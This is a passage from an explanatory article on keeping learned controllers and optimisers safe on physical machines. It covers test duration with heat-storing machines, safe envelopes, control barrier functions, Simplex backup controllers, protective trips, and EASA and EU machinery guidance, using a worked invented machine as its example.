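In that trial the pressure limit was known from the start, and the program had to find which settings would exceed it. If the owner of the invented machine knows the trip setting, they can find which speeds would trip the machine in the same way. Otherwise, they have no number to compare the pessimistic temperature with. Output can't serve as a safety signal instead, because it gives no warning before the trip.

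### How long to wait

SafeOpt also assumes that one test does not affect the next. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes this setting as one where decisions do not cause "state transitions". A machine that stores heat violates that assumption, and even a careful owner can choose an unsafe speed if a test is too short.

The operator in the first section stopped a trial of speed 90 after ten minutes and concluded that the speed was fine. Suppose a more cautious owner follows the stepwise procedure, with the correct maximum rate of 2.5 °C, but also allows only ten minutes for each test. At speed 72.7 the thermometer reads 73.9 °C instead of the 88.4 °C at which the machine would settle. The next calculation gives

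72.7 + (100 − 73.9) / 2.5 ≈ 83.1,

so the owner moves to speed 83.1. Another ten minutes there ends at about 83.5 °C, again with no sign of trouble. But if the owner leaves the machine at that speed, it trips after about 44 minutes. The assumed rate was correct for steady temperatures, and the owner applied it to readings that were still rising.

Waiting solves this, but at speed 72.7 the machine takes about 90 minutes to come within one degree of its steady temperature. An owner who knows the 30-minute time constant can instead calculate the steady temperature from a ten-minute test, because the machine completes 28% of the change in that time. However, the calculation divides the measured change by 0.28, so a reading that is 1 °C too low makes the estimate 3.5 °C too low.

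Zimmer and colleagues handled delays by giving their models past settings, going back three time steps, as well as the current ones. That suits pressure, which responds quickly. The history would have to cover an hour or two for the invented machine, and months for a slowly clogging filter.

### Protection outside the learned model

Engineers can also let a learned model suggest actions and have a simpler system restrict what reaches the machine. Each of these protections requires someone to know something about the machine's limit in advance.

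| Protection | What someone must know |
|---|---|
| Fixed safe envelope | a range of settings that is safe in all permitted conditions |
| Control barrier function | the limit, and how the machine moves towards it |
| Backup controller | a setting that will still be safe when the switch happens, and how late it can happen |
| Protective trip | which quantity causes damage, at what value, and where to measure it |

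A safe envelope is the set of operating conditions a system is allowed to use. The simplest one for the invented machine is a speed between 40 and 60, which a program can enforce by rejecting any other speed. But that range is safe only while the filter is clean, and a wider range might also need a maximum that changes with the room temperature.

A control barrier function allows more freedom by limiting how fast the machine may approach a boundary. The engineer defines a quantity *h* that is positive on the safe side, such as *h* = 100 − T, and allows only actions for which

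d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*.

The closer the machine gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. With γ at 0.1 per minute, a machine that has settled at speed 60 may go straight to speed 90 and stay there for about 14 minutes, until it reaches 88.9 °C. The program then gradually lowers the speed towards 79, so the owner gets a short burst of high output without a trip. But the program needs the heating coefficient to calculate which speeds satisfy the condition. If the filter clogs and nobody updates the coefficient, the program will allow speeds that are too high and the machine will trip.

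In *PCARNN–DCBF*, Yu and Scheidegger (2025) use the same idea to keep a vehicle inside an area drawn on a map. Their *h* is the distance to the edge. A program predicts where the vehicle is heading and changes the steering and braking only as much as needed to keep it inside. In a driving simulator, this worked better with their hybrid model of the vehicle's motion than with a purely physical one. A barrier function can therefore depend on a learned model, which may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The boundary came from the map, so the system did not have to discover it.

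A third approach keeps a simpler controller in reserve. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, an advanced controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks its state. If the system gets too close to the edge of the region from which the simple controller can recover it, the monitor switches to the simple controller. In the cooling trials described earlier, Trane's rule-based controller was similarly ready to take over. A detector for unfamiliar conditions can trigger the same switch.

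The backup has to be safe in the conditions that make it necessary. Suppose the monitor switches the invented machine to a backup speed of 60 at 95 °C. With a clean filter, the machine then cools towards 68.2 °C. If a clogged filter caused the overheating, the switch only delays the trip, because the machine still heats towards 102.8 °C. A backup speed of 40 would work in both cases, since the machine would settle at 59.6 °C even with the clogged filter.

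A hard-wired trip, such as a temperature switch that cuts the power, is the protection that depends least on software. It works whatever the learned model predicts, and the owner needn't know its setting. But the manufacturer must have known what temperature causes damage and where to put the sensor. A sensor on the outside of a motor may respond too late when the windings inside overheat.

### What official bodies ask for

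The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024) asks the applicant to define the permitted conditions for a learned component. These form an "operational design domain", a list of operating parameters with their permitted ranges, where the range of one may depend on the value of another. Experts on the system should then review whether the list is correct and complete.

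The system should also monitor itself in use by checking whether its inputs are within the domain, in both range and distribution, and whether its outputs and stated confidence are within set bounds. When a surrogate replaces a simulation, the developer should account for the extra uncertainty. The invented machine's trip is one of the "strong discontinuities" that, according to the guidance, can make a good surrogate hard to build.

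Under this guidance, the machine's owner would have to write down the speed range, the room temperature and, if the expert reviewers think of it, the state of the filter. The review is the most useful part, because the owner could not learn from the logs that the filter belongs on the list.

The guidance is not binding and describes its contents as a first set of objectives that anticipate future requirements. EASA (2026) listed two further steps, both still proposals, in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. One is detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. The other is a new issue of the guidance. EASA announced that the new issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present, and comments on it closed on 12 August 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's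 *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to incorporate the general specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

Factory machines come under different rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and the laws on aviation safety and machinery, and took effect on 27 July. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the change exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and leaves it to the machinery rules. Those rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

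The machinery rules require manufacturers of machines whose behaviour evolves to assess hazards that are "foreseeable at the time of placing the machinery" on the market, according to a passage quoted by IBF Solutions, a consultancy. Manufacturers must therefore look for the machine's limits, but this can't reveal a limit that nobody could have foreseen.

### If the machine trips, what is the harm?

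A single machine that is cheap to restart may not need these precautions if it has a protective trip. The trip prevents damage, so the owner can reasonably find the limit by letting the optimiser try speed 90 and seeing whether the machine trips.

Running at speed 90 until the machine stops is a poor way to run it. The machine makes 80 units in about 27 minutes and then stops. Suppose it restarts automatically once it has cooled to 68.2 °C, which takes about 17 minutes if it cools with the same time constant. Each cycle then lasts about 43 minutes, so the average output is 111 units an hour, compared with 120 at speed 60 and 158 at speed 79.

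Stopping can also be dangerous. A walking robot may fall if its motors shut down, and a hospital or data centre may overheat if its cooling plant shuts down. The shutdown protects one component but endangers whatever depends on it, so the system needs a backup that keeps working.

A trip also responds only to the hazard its designer planned for. Challenger's engine controllers monitored turbine temperature and responded to overheating as designed, but by then the booster joint had already failed. If a bearing in the invented machine began to break apart from vibration at speed 85, the temperature trip would not stop the machine for another 39 minutes.
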